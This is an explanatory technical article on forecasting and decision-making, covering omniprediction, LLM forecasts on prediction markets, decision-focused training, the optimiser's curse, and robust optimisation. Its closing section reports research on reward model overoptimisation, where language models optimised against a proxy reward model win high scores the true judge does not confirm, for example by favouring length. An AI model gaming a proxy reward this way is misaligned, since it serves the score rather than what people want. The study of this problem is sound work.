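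**Omniprediction** sets a higher standard than a constant. The forecaster picks a class H of rival rules, which may use everything known about a case, and a class of losses that users might care about. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the class,

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

where k turns a forecast into the best response for that loss. A forecaster who only repeats the long-run average fails this test if any rule in H does clearly better. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, build on an argument that compares the real world with a simulated one, in which the forecasts themselves generate the outcomes. Best-responding is optimal in the simulated world by construction. If every user's loss and every rival's loss are nearly the same in both worlds, it must be nearly optimal in the real one.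 For users' losses, it is enough that forecasts are right on average above and below every threshold, which is much easier to achieve than full calibration.

### What the guarantees cost

These are the total regrets after T rounds, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

| Guarantee | Regret | Computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration, K outcomes | K^(5/4)·√T for any bounded loss; log T for smooth ones such as squared error | Efficient | Frongillo and colleagues |
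| Omniprediction, yes/no outcomes | √(T log\|H\|) | Efficient, given a routine that can search H | Okoroafor and colleagues |
| Low swap regret for every user with k actions, two-dimensional outcomes | √(kT) | Polynomial in T | Rivkin and colleagues |
| The same, d-dimensional outcomes | d·√(kT) | Much slower | Rivkin and colleagues |

With regret of order √T, a user whose daily utility lies between 0 and 1 loses roughly 100 over 10,000 days, or 0.01 a day. The omniprediction rate nearly matches the best possible rate for one known loss, so serving everybody takes hardly any extra data. An earlier method needed about 1/ε¹⁰ examples, while a single loss needs 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is ten billion examples compared with a hundred, ignoring constants. The need for a search routine is a real restriction, though, because finding the best rule in a rich class can be hard.

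Rivkin and colleagues use geometry to get their two-dimensional result. A forecast for three possible outcomes has two free numbers, so it is a point on a flat surface. Each user's actions divide that surface into polygons, one for each action. The forecaster doesn't know the polygons, but any polygon can be split into triangles, and a user with k actions has only on the order of k triangles in total. The forecaster therefore only has to keep the errors small on average within every possible triangle. In higher dimensions, their algorithm instead tracks roughly T^(kd²) ways of dividing the space. For 100 days, three actions and three dimensions, that is 10⁵⁴, so the result shows that the rate is achievable but doesn't provide a practical method.

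None of these guarantees protects anyone from a forecast that changes what it predicts, like the cancer forecast that led doctors to stop treatment.

Users also need a way to check a forecaster, and Gopalan and colleagues ask that an approximate form of calibration come with an efficient audit. The natural measure is calibration decision loss, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) derives from the payoff a user loses by trusting miscalibrated forecasts. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that no measure can both bound this loss for users who best-respond exactly to forecasts and be estimated reliably from a sample. If every forecast in the sample is a different number, a rule chosen in hindsight can match each one to its outcome, so even a perfect forecaster appears miscalibrated.

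Their remedy is for users to round the forecast before acting on it. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, rounding introduces an error of about 1/10, and chance adds about √(10/1,000), also 1/10. The error from simple binning shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is the number of cases. Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure uses soft bins and comes close to the best possible rate.

### Forecast scores and betting returns

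Prediction markets let researchers compare the quality of forecasts with the money they earn. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as the market's probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Language models were given the same news and prices, and their forecasts were collected for 1,367 events settled by October 2025. The betting rule put $1 on every market, on whichever side the model's forecast implied was underpriced. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

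| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.054 | $0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | $0.884 |

None of the 23 models and variants broke even. DeepSeek-R1's forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, yet it lost less money than Grok-4. The ranking by payout is unreliable, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 9 cents either way, but the mismatch between forecast quality and payout also has a systematic cause.

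A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a $0.50 contract on an event whose true probability is 0.6. A forecast of 0.45 has an expected squared error of 0.2625, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. Yet the more accurate forecaster bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the other bets on it and gains 10 cents. This happens because each bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price.

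A bettor can also vary the stake. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove that a suitable stake gives

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price, the divergence is how far apart they are, and the liquidity loss is the money the bettor loses by moving the price. For squared error, the stake is twice the difference between forecast and price. The forecaster at 0.9 buys 0.8 contracts and gains 8 cents on average, which is the sum of the score gap (0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08) and the divergence (0.4² = 0.16). With this stake, anyone who beats the market's score makes money on average, provided the divergence covers the liquidity loss. Other popular rules, including betting everything on the largest disagreement, don't guarantee this.

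On a larger set of past markets, three newer models beat the market's score. Using the squared-error rule to set stakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 39%, Claude Fable 5 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. A version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market but still returned 17%, because its forecasts diverged from the market's prices. Claude Fable 5's return was 48 percentage points lower when it bet only on the largest disagreement within each event. But most of the 18 models tested lost money, and the simulation assumed that bets don't move prices. Gu and colleagues, who include a researcher at Kalshi, also ran a live test in which Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, an 80% return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%.

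## Training the predictor for the decision it feeds

The town's forecaster works for one office that makes one kind of decision, and can therefore fit the predictor to reduce decision loss instead of forecast error. Researchers call this decision-focused training. The usual method, prediction-focused training, fits the predictor before taking the decision into account.

### Two predictors for one market

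Suppose two predictors forecast the profits in the stall market:

| | A at North | A at South | B at North | B at South | Other five figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True profit | $600 | $500 | $550 | $300 | |
| Predictor 1 | $650 | $450 | $500 | $350 | Exact |
| Predictor 2 | $700 | $600 | $650 | $400 | $100 too high |

Predictor 1 is wrong by $50 in four of the nine places, so its squared errors add up to 10,000. Predictor 2 is wrong by $100 in all nine, for a total of 90,000. Predictor 1 is therefore far better by the usual standard, squared error.

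But all four of its errors favour the same wrong assignment. It forecasts $650 + $350 + $300 = $1,300 for A at North, B at South and C at East, and $500 + $450 + $300 = $1,250 for the actual best assignment. The town follows the forecast and earns $1,200 instead of $1,350, a decision loss of $150. Predictor 2 has no decision loss, like the earlier forecaster who was $100 too high everywhere.

### A loss without a slope

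Elmachtoub and Grigas call the decision loss on a single case the SPO loss, after "smart predict, then optimize". They define it for costs. For profits, let p be the list of true values, p̂ the forecast, and w*(p) the best allowed assignment when the profits are p, written as a list of ones and zeros. Then

SPO(p̂, p) = p·w*(p) − p·w*(p̂)

If the forecast leaves several assignments tied for best, the formula uses the one that turns out worst. Without that rule, a predictor that output zero for every stall at every pitch would leave all six assignments tied and could get a perfect score of zero. The formula also requires the true profit of all nine pairings on each past day, so the town would have to estimate the six it never sees.

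Developers usually train a model by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change if each forecast moved slightly (the gradient), then adjust the model's settings to lower the loss. The gradient of the SPO loss is nearly always zero. For example, raising Predictor 1's forecast for A at North from $650 to $651 leaves the assignment unchanged, so the loss is still $150.

Liu explains the problem geometrically. A forecast of nine profits is a point in nine-dimensional space. The points that make a particular assignment best form a cone, because multiplying every profit by the same positive number doesn't change which assignment is best. The market has six assignments, so six cones fill the space. The loss is constant inside a cone, so its gradient there is zero, and the loss can jump at a boundary between cones. Predictor 2's forecast is far from the true profits but in the same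 cone, while Predictor 1's is much closer but in a different cone.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas avoid this problem with a substitute loss, SPO+, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and whose slope guides the predictor towards better forecasts. SPO+ is also convex (bowl-shaped) in the forecasts, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

To derive it, write w* for the truly best assignment and ŵ for the one the town picks. Adding and subtracting 2p̂·ŵ doesn't change the loss:

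SPO = p·w* + (2p̂ − p)·ŵ − 2p̂·ŵ

Now make two replacements, neither of which can lower the result. In the middle term, replace ŵ with whichever allowed assignment makes that term largest. In the last term, replace ŵ with w*. The forecast total of w* can't be higher than that of ŵ, which the town chose for having the highest, so the formula now subtracts the same amount or less. This gives

SPO+ = max over w of (2p̂ − p)·w − (2p̂ − p)·w*

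The 2 is a convention, since a different multiplier would only rescale the trained forecasts. The expression 2p̂ − p equals the true profits plus twice the forecast error, so SPO+ is the amount by which the truly best assignment falls short of the apparent best when every forecast error is doubled.

Doubling Predictor 1's errors gives $700 for A at North, $400 for A at South, $450 for B at North and $400 for B at South. The truly best assignment then totals $1,150 and the wrong one $1,400, so SPO+ is 250. Doubling Predictor 2's errors makes every figure $200 too high. The best assignment still ranks first, so SPO+ is zero.

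The difference between the losses is clearer if the four errors of Predictor 1 grow together from a small size:

| Each of the four errors | Summed squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 400 | $0 | 0 |
| $25 | 2,500 | $0 | 50 |
| $35 | 4,900 | $0 | 130 |
| $40 | 6,400 | $150 | 170 |
| $50 | 10,000 | $150 | 250 |

The decision loss jumps when the errors pass $37.50. SPO+ starts rising at $18.75, so it also penalises forecasts that lead to the right decision by a narrow margin.

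A gradient of SPO+ is twice the difference between the assignment that would be best if the forecast errors were doubled and the truly best one. For Predictor 1, it is +2 for A at North and B at South, −2 for A at South and B at North, and zero elsewhere. A training step therefore lowers the two forecasts with a gradient of +2 and raises the two with a gradient of −2, moving all four in the right direction.

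Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the expected SPO+ loss over the full data distribution also minimises the expected SPO loss, provided the unknown costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds for finite data, showing that a nearly minimal SPO+ loss guarantees a nearly minimal SPO loss.

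### What the methods need and cost

Each SPO+ training step requires solving an optimisation problem. With 1,000 past cases and 100 passes through them, that is 100,000 problems. The problem with three stalls can be solved almost instantly, but if a delivery company's routing problem takes a second, training takes about 28 hours. Much of the research since has been about avoiding this computation or handling problems that SPO+ can't.

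| Method | What it needs | Solving during training |
|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | Linear objective, known constraints, true values on record | Once per case per pass |
| Differentiable solver | A smooth convex problem, or one smoothed to look like it | Once per case per pass, plus the slope calculation |
| Perturbation | Any solver that returns decisions | Once per random draw |
| Learned loss | A way to compute what a decision costs | Dozens or hundreds of times per case |
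| WISE | Linear objective, true values on record | Never |

A differentiable solver uses the equations that hold at the best decision to calculate how that decision changes with the forecast. This suits decisions that can change by small amounts, such as how much money an investor puts in each fund. A market stall has to go entirely on one pitch, so developers add a term to the objective that favours in-between answers, such as half of stall A on each of two pitches. The predictor then trains on a slightly different problem from the real one.

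Perturbation methods add random noise to the forecast and average the results, which turns the jump in decision loss into a slope. If noise moves the $35 errors in the last table together by up to $10 either way, they exceed $37.50 in 37.5% of draws, and the average decision loss is $56. With errors of $40, the average is $94, so training can use the slope to reduce the errors. The solver can be a black box or even a rule of thumb, but it has to run again for each draw.

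Learned losses are quick-to-compute formulas fitted to a sample of decision losses. They can handle uncertain constraints, as long as someone can quantify the loss from repairing a plan that breaks one. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) compared several of them on packing and covering problems. One established method, LODL, sampled 250 decisions per training case. The paper's own method fits a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and calls the solver only where that uncertainty is high. It needed 30 to 42 solves per case and usually led to better decisions. Another method, LANCER, often did worse than ordinary prediction training. SPO+ clearly beat all of the learned losses on the problem where it applied.

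Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, remove the solver from training altogether. They start from two facts about linear objectives: multiplying a forecast by a positive number doesn't change the decision, and a wrong decision costs more when the true values are large. Their WISE loss compares the forecast with the direction of the true list and gives more weight to cases with larger values:

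WISE(p̂, p) = ‖p‖ × ‖p̂ − p/‖p‖‖²

Here ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of p. On a shortest-path benchmark, training with WISE was 4 to 100 times faster than with methods that call a solver. WISE also led to better routes when a linear model was nearly right, and it stayed competitive when the linear model was badly wrong.

However, the formula doesn't include the constraints, so WISE can't account for which stalls compete for which pitch. The angle between Predictor 2's list and the true profits is 3.9 degrees, and Predictor 1's is 4.8 degrees, so in this case the predictor with the smaller angle also leads to the better decision. If Predictor 1's errors were $40 instead of $50, its angle would be 3.8 degrees, smaller than Predictor 2's, but the town would still choose the wrong assignment.

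### Simple models and rich ones

Decision-focused training helps most when the model class is too simple to contain the truth, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a hill road takes 10 minutes in clear weather, 20 with an inch of snow and 90 with two inches, and a valley road always takes 35. A van driver should take the hill road unless there are two inches of snow. The driver's predictor can only draw a straight line:

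| Snow | True time on hill road | Least-squares line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One inch | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Two inches | 90 | 80 | 60 |

The least-squares line has a summed squared error of 600, the lowest any straight line can reach. But it predicts 40 minutes for the hill road on one-inch days, so the driver takes the valley road and wastes 15 minutes. With the other line, the error is 1,100 but the driver chooses the faster road every time. Since no straight line can be accurate at every depth of snow, decision-focused training favours accuracy where errors would change the choice. A model that could output any number for each depth would learn 10, 20 and 90, and either kind of training would work.

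In shortest-path simulations, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the benefit of training with SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was strongly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method.

The advantage can reverse when the model class includes the true relationship. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that in this case, for linear objectives, ordinary training followed by optimisation approaches the best possible decisions significantly faster as data accumulate than training for the decision does. Small forecast errors change the decision only when two options are nearly tied, and any particular problem has a limited share of near-ties. As forecasts improve, wrong decisions become rarer and less harmful.

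For nonlinear objectives, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) reaches a similar but stronger conclusion. With enough data and a model class that contains the true model, ordinary training improves the whole distribution of regret, including its bad tail, compared with decision-focused training. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, extend the comparison to limited data and varying degrees of misspecification. When the model is misspecified, decision-focused training reduces the two largest terms in the regret, but ordinary training can still do better if the model is only slightly wrong.

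Liu's explanation is that turning forecasts into decisions discards information. Training on squared error uses the exact length of every trip over the hill. The driver's decision loss depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 35 minutes, so forecasts of 36 and 90 minutes are equally good on a day when the road took 90. Ignoring the exact lengths helps if the model can't fit them all anyway, but it wastes information if the model can.

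Training the predictor for one decision also makes its forecasts less useful for anything else. In a two-road example by Elmachtoub and Grigas, the lines that led to perfect decisions on the training data predicted travel times far from the real ones. A town with such a predictor could place its stalls well but couldn't tell A's owner what to expect at South. If the town opened a fourth pitch, the boundaries between cones would move and it might have to retrain the predictor.

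### Results on benchmarks and in markets

Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, compared both kinds of training on five tasks, along with a blend of the two. The knapsack tasks involve choosing the most valuable items that fit a limit, and the advertising tasks involve choosing websites to reach the most users. The scores are decision losses scaled so that 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is a very bad one:

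| Task | Prediction-focused | Decision-focused | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.066 |
| Knapsack, varying weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.201 |
| Advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.102 |
| Advertising with 500 decoys | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.278 |
| Share portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.504 |

The knapsack results varied too much between runs for the gap between the two pure methods to mean much. Decision-focused training did better on the advertising tasks and made no difference on the portfolio task.

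The blend was better than either pure method on all five. In the advertising task, the gradient of the prediction loss was often about 100 times larger than that of the decision loss, and the two usually pointed in conflicting directions, so adding them lets the prediction loss dominate. Jeon and colleagues scale both gradients to the same length and step in the direction halfway between them. This gives training a direction where the decision loss is flat.

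Tests on real market data are less conclusive. Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, simulated investing in American exchange-traded funds from 2016 to 2024. Each month they retrained linear predictors on the previous year's data, chose a new portfolio and deducted a 0.5% fee on the amount traded. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to volatility, so a higher ratio is better.

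| Strategy | Yearly return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 14.05% | 19.09% | 0.785 |
| SPO+, fee in the objective | 10.54% | 15.75% | 0.715 |
| SPO+, robust to 1% forecast changes | 9.67% | 15.09% | 0.688 |
| Prediction-focused | 9.00% | 14.76% | 0.659 |
| SPO+, robust to 10% forecast changes | 8.09% | 14.96% | 0.595 |
| SPO+, fee and a penalty on concentration | 7.69% | 15.74% | 0.550 |

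Two of the five versions of decision-focused training that Wang and Hasuike tested did worse than the prediction-focused baseline, although they conclude that it consistently improves decisions. The ranking also changed with the market. The version with the fee in its objective returned 47% in 2020, when the baseline returned 21%, but only 8% in 2024, when the baseline returned 15%. Over nine years, chance moves a Sharpe ratio by about 1/√9, or 0.33, which is much more than the 0.13 difference between plain SPO+ and the baseline. However, chance would affect strategies that hold similar funds in partly the same way.

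Portfolio problems may not offer large gains. In a simulation with 25 stocks, Wan and Liu also found smaller differences between methods than on routing or packing problems. They attribute this to the limit on risk, which gives the set of allowed portfolios a curved edge. A small forecast error then shifts the chosen portfolio slightly instead of switching it to a different one.

### When the constraints are uncertain

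The forecasts so far have concerned the objective. If the unknown quantity is in a constraint, a wrong forecast can produce a plan that can't be carried out. If a van holds 100 crates, a capacity forecast of 90 wastes space and one of 110 produces a load that doesn't fit, but squared error penalises both errors equally.

*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) trains the predictor with two penalties. The first applies when the forecast leads to a plan that breaks a true constraint, and the second when the forecast rules out the plan that is truly best. The user weights the first penalty by α, between 0 and 1, and the second by 1 − α. With α at 1, a van loaded according to the forecast would never be overloaded, but it might leave empty.

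They tested this on two knapsack problems with 50 items, one with unknown weights and one with unknown capacities, and on a brass factory that buys ore from ten suppliers without knowing its exact copper and zinc content. These are the shares of plans that broke a constraint:

| Problem | Squared error | Two penalties, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown item weights | 33% | 6% |
| Unknown capacities | 60% | 4% |
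| Brass production | 53% | 18% |

The safer plans were less profitable or, in the factory's case, more expensive. Whether 6% is worth the money depends on what happens when a plan fails. Three earlier methods for uncertain constraints mostly did worse than training on squared error, and over 99% of one method's plans broke constraints when the weights were unknown. Training for the decision doesn't guarantee a workable plan unless the loss properly penalises unworkable ones.

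### A field trial in maternal health

The best evidence outside simulation comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff can phone only a few each week. A small world model (a learned model that predicts how a situation changes after an action) estimates how each woman's listening would change with and without a call, and a planning rule selects whom to phone.

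*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared the usual programme, which had no live calls, with two versions of this system that differed only in how the model was trained. The group without calls had 1,765 drops in engagement. Prediction-focused training reduced drops by 10%, and decision-focused training reduced them by 31%, or roughly 550. But in an earlier pilot, a system with prediction-focused training had cut drops by about 30%, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other groups of women.

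### Choosing how to train

Prediction-focused training is a good first step because it is fast, standard software supports it, and other people can use the forecasts. One can then measure the decision loss by running the optimiser on cases held back from training. If the loss is small compared with what is at stake, the predictor is good enough. If it is large, misspecification may be the cause, so a more flexible model or more informative data is worth trying.

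Decision-focused training is worth trying if the loss stays high, or if the model has to remain simple because data are scarce or people need to understand it. If the objective is linear and the constraints are known, SPO+ is the first method to try, and WISE is an alternative when each solve is slow. When the constraints are uncertain, the loss should include a penalty for plans that fail. Adding some prediction loss makes training steadier. Prediction-focused training is the better choice if several different decisions depend on the forecast or the constraints change often.

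The decision-focused version is worth keeping only if it does better on fresh cases by more than chance would explain. If it brings the town an extra $15 a day on average over 100 test days, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of $100, the standard error is $100/√100 = $10, so the gain could easily be luck. The same average over 400 days would have a standard error of $5, and the town could switch with some confidence.

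## Keeping the optimiser from exploiting forecast errors

However the town trains its predictor, some forecasts will be too high and others too low. An optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is often too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

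### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average. But the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so a manager who picks that project expects 1.54 and gets 0. This is the optimiser's curse, also called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of options:

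| Options compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest estimate | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any set of options with unbiased estimates. Write V for an option's true value, V̂ for its estimate, c for the option chosen and b for the truly best one. Then

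V̂(c) − V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b)

because b is worth at least as much as c, and c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, the manager nearly always picks it, and its estimate is right on average. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share the same errors. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is $10 too high or $10 too low with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is $5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average error is zero.

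Disappointment, the gap between the forecast and what is actually earned, differs from decision loss. In the stall market, Predictor 1's decision loss was $150, but the disappointment was $100, because the forecast was $1,300 and the stalls earned $1,200. Predictor 2 had no decision loss, but its forecast total was $300 too high, so the town would be $300 short if it had already spent the full forecast amount.

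### A ceiling on the loss

The decision loss can never exceed twice the largest estimation error among the options considered. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove this for planners that minimise a cost, and the argument for values is the same. Let g be the largest error in either direction. Then

V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − g ≥ V̂(b) − g ≥ V(b) − 2g

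The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than g, and the middle step holds because c has the highest estimate.

Predictor 1's forecast was $100 too low for the best assignment and $100 too high for the one the town picked. No other total was off by more than $50, so g is $100 and the ceiling is $200. The actual loss was $150, which is $50 below the ceiling, because the two forecast totals were $50 apart. The ceiling can be far above the loss. For Predictor 2, the ceiling is $600 and the loss was zero.

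The proof assumes that the optimiser finds the highest estimate. If it stops at an option whose estimate is δ below the highest, the ceiling becomes 2g + δ (van de Poll, 2026, *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity*). A better search can reduce δ but not g.

Developers normally report an average error, which can be tiny even when g is huge. Suppose a shop uses profit forecasts to choose which of 1,000 products to promote. The forecasts are exact for 999 products, the best of which would earn $500. The last product is forecast to earn $1,000 but would earn nothing. The average error is only $1, yet the shop picks the last product and forgoes $500. If that forecast had been $1,000 too low instead, the shop would have lost nothing, because an error on a bad option does harm only if it makes the option look good.

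The average also covers only cases like those on record. A model can be perfect on all of those and wrong by any amount elsewhere (You et al.), which is especially dangerous for planners that go outside their training data.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the decision-maker believed about such options beforehand. If true values and noise are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

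prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

With a prior mean of 0 and equal prior and noise variances, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1. Suppose ten projects have true values with variance 1, and their estimates add noise with variance 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, while the true value of that project averages 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the optimiser's curse.

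If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the value the manager expects but not which project the manager chooses. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. An estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.2, so the manager chooses the second project.

With the right prior, shrinkage loses nothing on average, because it finds the option with the highest expected value. Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where to get the prior. A record of similar past projects is a good source. If the prior is too narrow, the manager will dismiss a truly exceptional project as noise.

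### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation needs only a range for each unknown quantity, called an uncertainty set. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst value within that set is highest. An option worth 100 ± 40 could be worth as little as 60, while one worth 90 ± 10 is worth at least 80, so the decision-maker picks the second. If the midpoints are right on average, this choice yields 10 less on average than the first option would.

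The uncertainty set can also contain probability distributions. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) looked for the least cautious way to estimate a decision's cost such that the chance of underestimating the chosen decision's cost falls roughly like e^(−rT), where T is the number of observations and r is a rate the user picks. They prove that the single best estimate is the worst average cost over all distributions within a distance r of the observed frequencies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. This adds a safety margin roughly proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the costs, so quadrupling r roughly doubles the margin.

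Another version of robust optimisation minimises the worst decision loss instead of maximising the worst value. Suppose two options will turn out to be worth either 60 and 100 or 140 and 80, respectively. Choosing the first option could lose 40 relative to the second, while choosing the second could lose 60 relative to the first. Minimising the worst loss therefore favours the first option, although the second has the better worst value (80 rather than 60).

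### Staying close to past behaviour

A third remedy penalises a new policy more the further it is from the old one, because the data contain more evidence about actions that people have often taken. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) judge policies for assigning treatments by their expected gain and by their z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays near the old policy and makes an improvement that is small but estimated with confidence. Raising the expected gain beyond that point lowers the expected z-score.

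For example, suppose changing the treatment of one group of patients has an expected gain of 10 with a standard error of 4, a z-score of 2.5. Changing a second group's treatment adds an expected gain of 2 with a standard error of 6. The total expected gain is then 12, the combined standard error is √(4² + 6²) = 7.2, and the z-score falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A hospital that wants convincing evidence should change only the first group's treatment, though it gives up an expected gain of 2.

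### Limiting the search

The curse grows with the number of options, but whether comparing fewer of them helps depends on the kind of error. The table shows the average true value of the option with the highest estimate. In the middle column, true values and noise both have variance 1. In the last column, one option in 1,000 also has a glitch, with an estimate of 10 but a true value of −5.

| Options searched | Ordinary noise | Noise and rare glitches |
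|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

When forecast errors are ordinary noise, a wider search still finds better options, even though the chosen option falls further short of its forecast, so limiting the search is a mistake. If some errors are glitches, widening the search improves the result at first, but the result then collapses because the optimiser will choose a glitch if it finds one, and a search through 1,000 options has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

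### Reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score another model's outputs. Its score is a forecast of what people would prefer, and the options are all the answers the language model could give. Developers can optimise against the score by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model until it produces high-scoring answers, or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

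Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push this too far. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against them and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

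best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drop to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

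They point out that the kind of noise in the shrinkage formula can slow the gold score's rise but can't make the score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping.

Direct alignment methods have the same problem, even though they train the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

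Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. For M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most about

σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling. The formula resembles the optimiser's curse because the problem does too: the highest of n standard normal draws averages roughly √(2 log n) when n is large.

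The law suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). Setting K lower wastes data, and setting it higher risks over-optimisation. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the ceiling by only 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although a curve in log M fitted almost as well. The judge was again a large reward model, so the law still has to be tested with human preferences.

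### Remedies for reward models

The general remedies all have counterparts here. One is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining their scores are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain score and β is now the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models score one answer 5 and 1, and both score another answer 2.5. With a very large β, the formula returns the average, so the first answer scores higher, 3 against 2.5. With β close to zero, it returns the lowest score, so the second answer scores higher, 2.5 against 1. With β at 10, the first answer scores 2.8. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the average, another common rule, gives nearly the same score.

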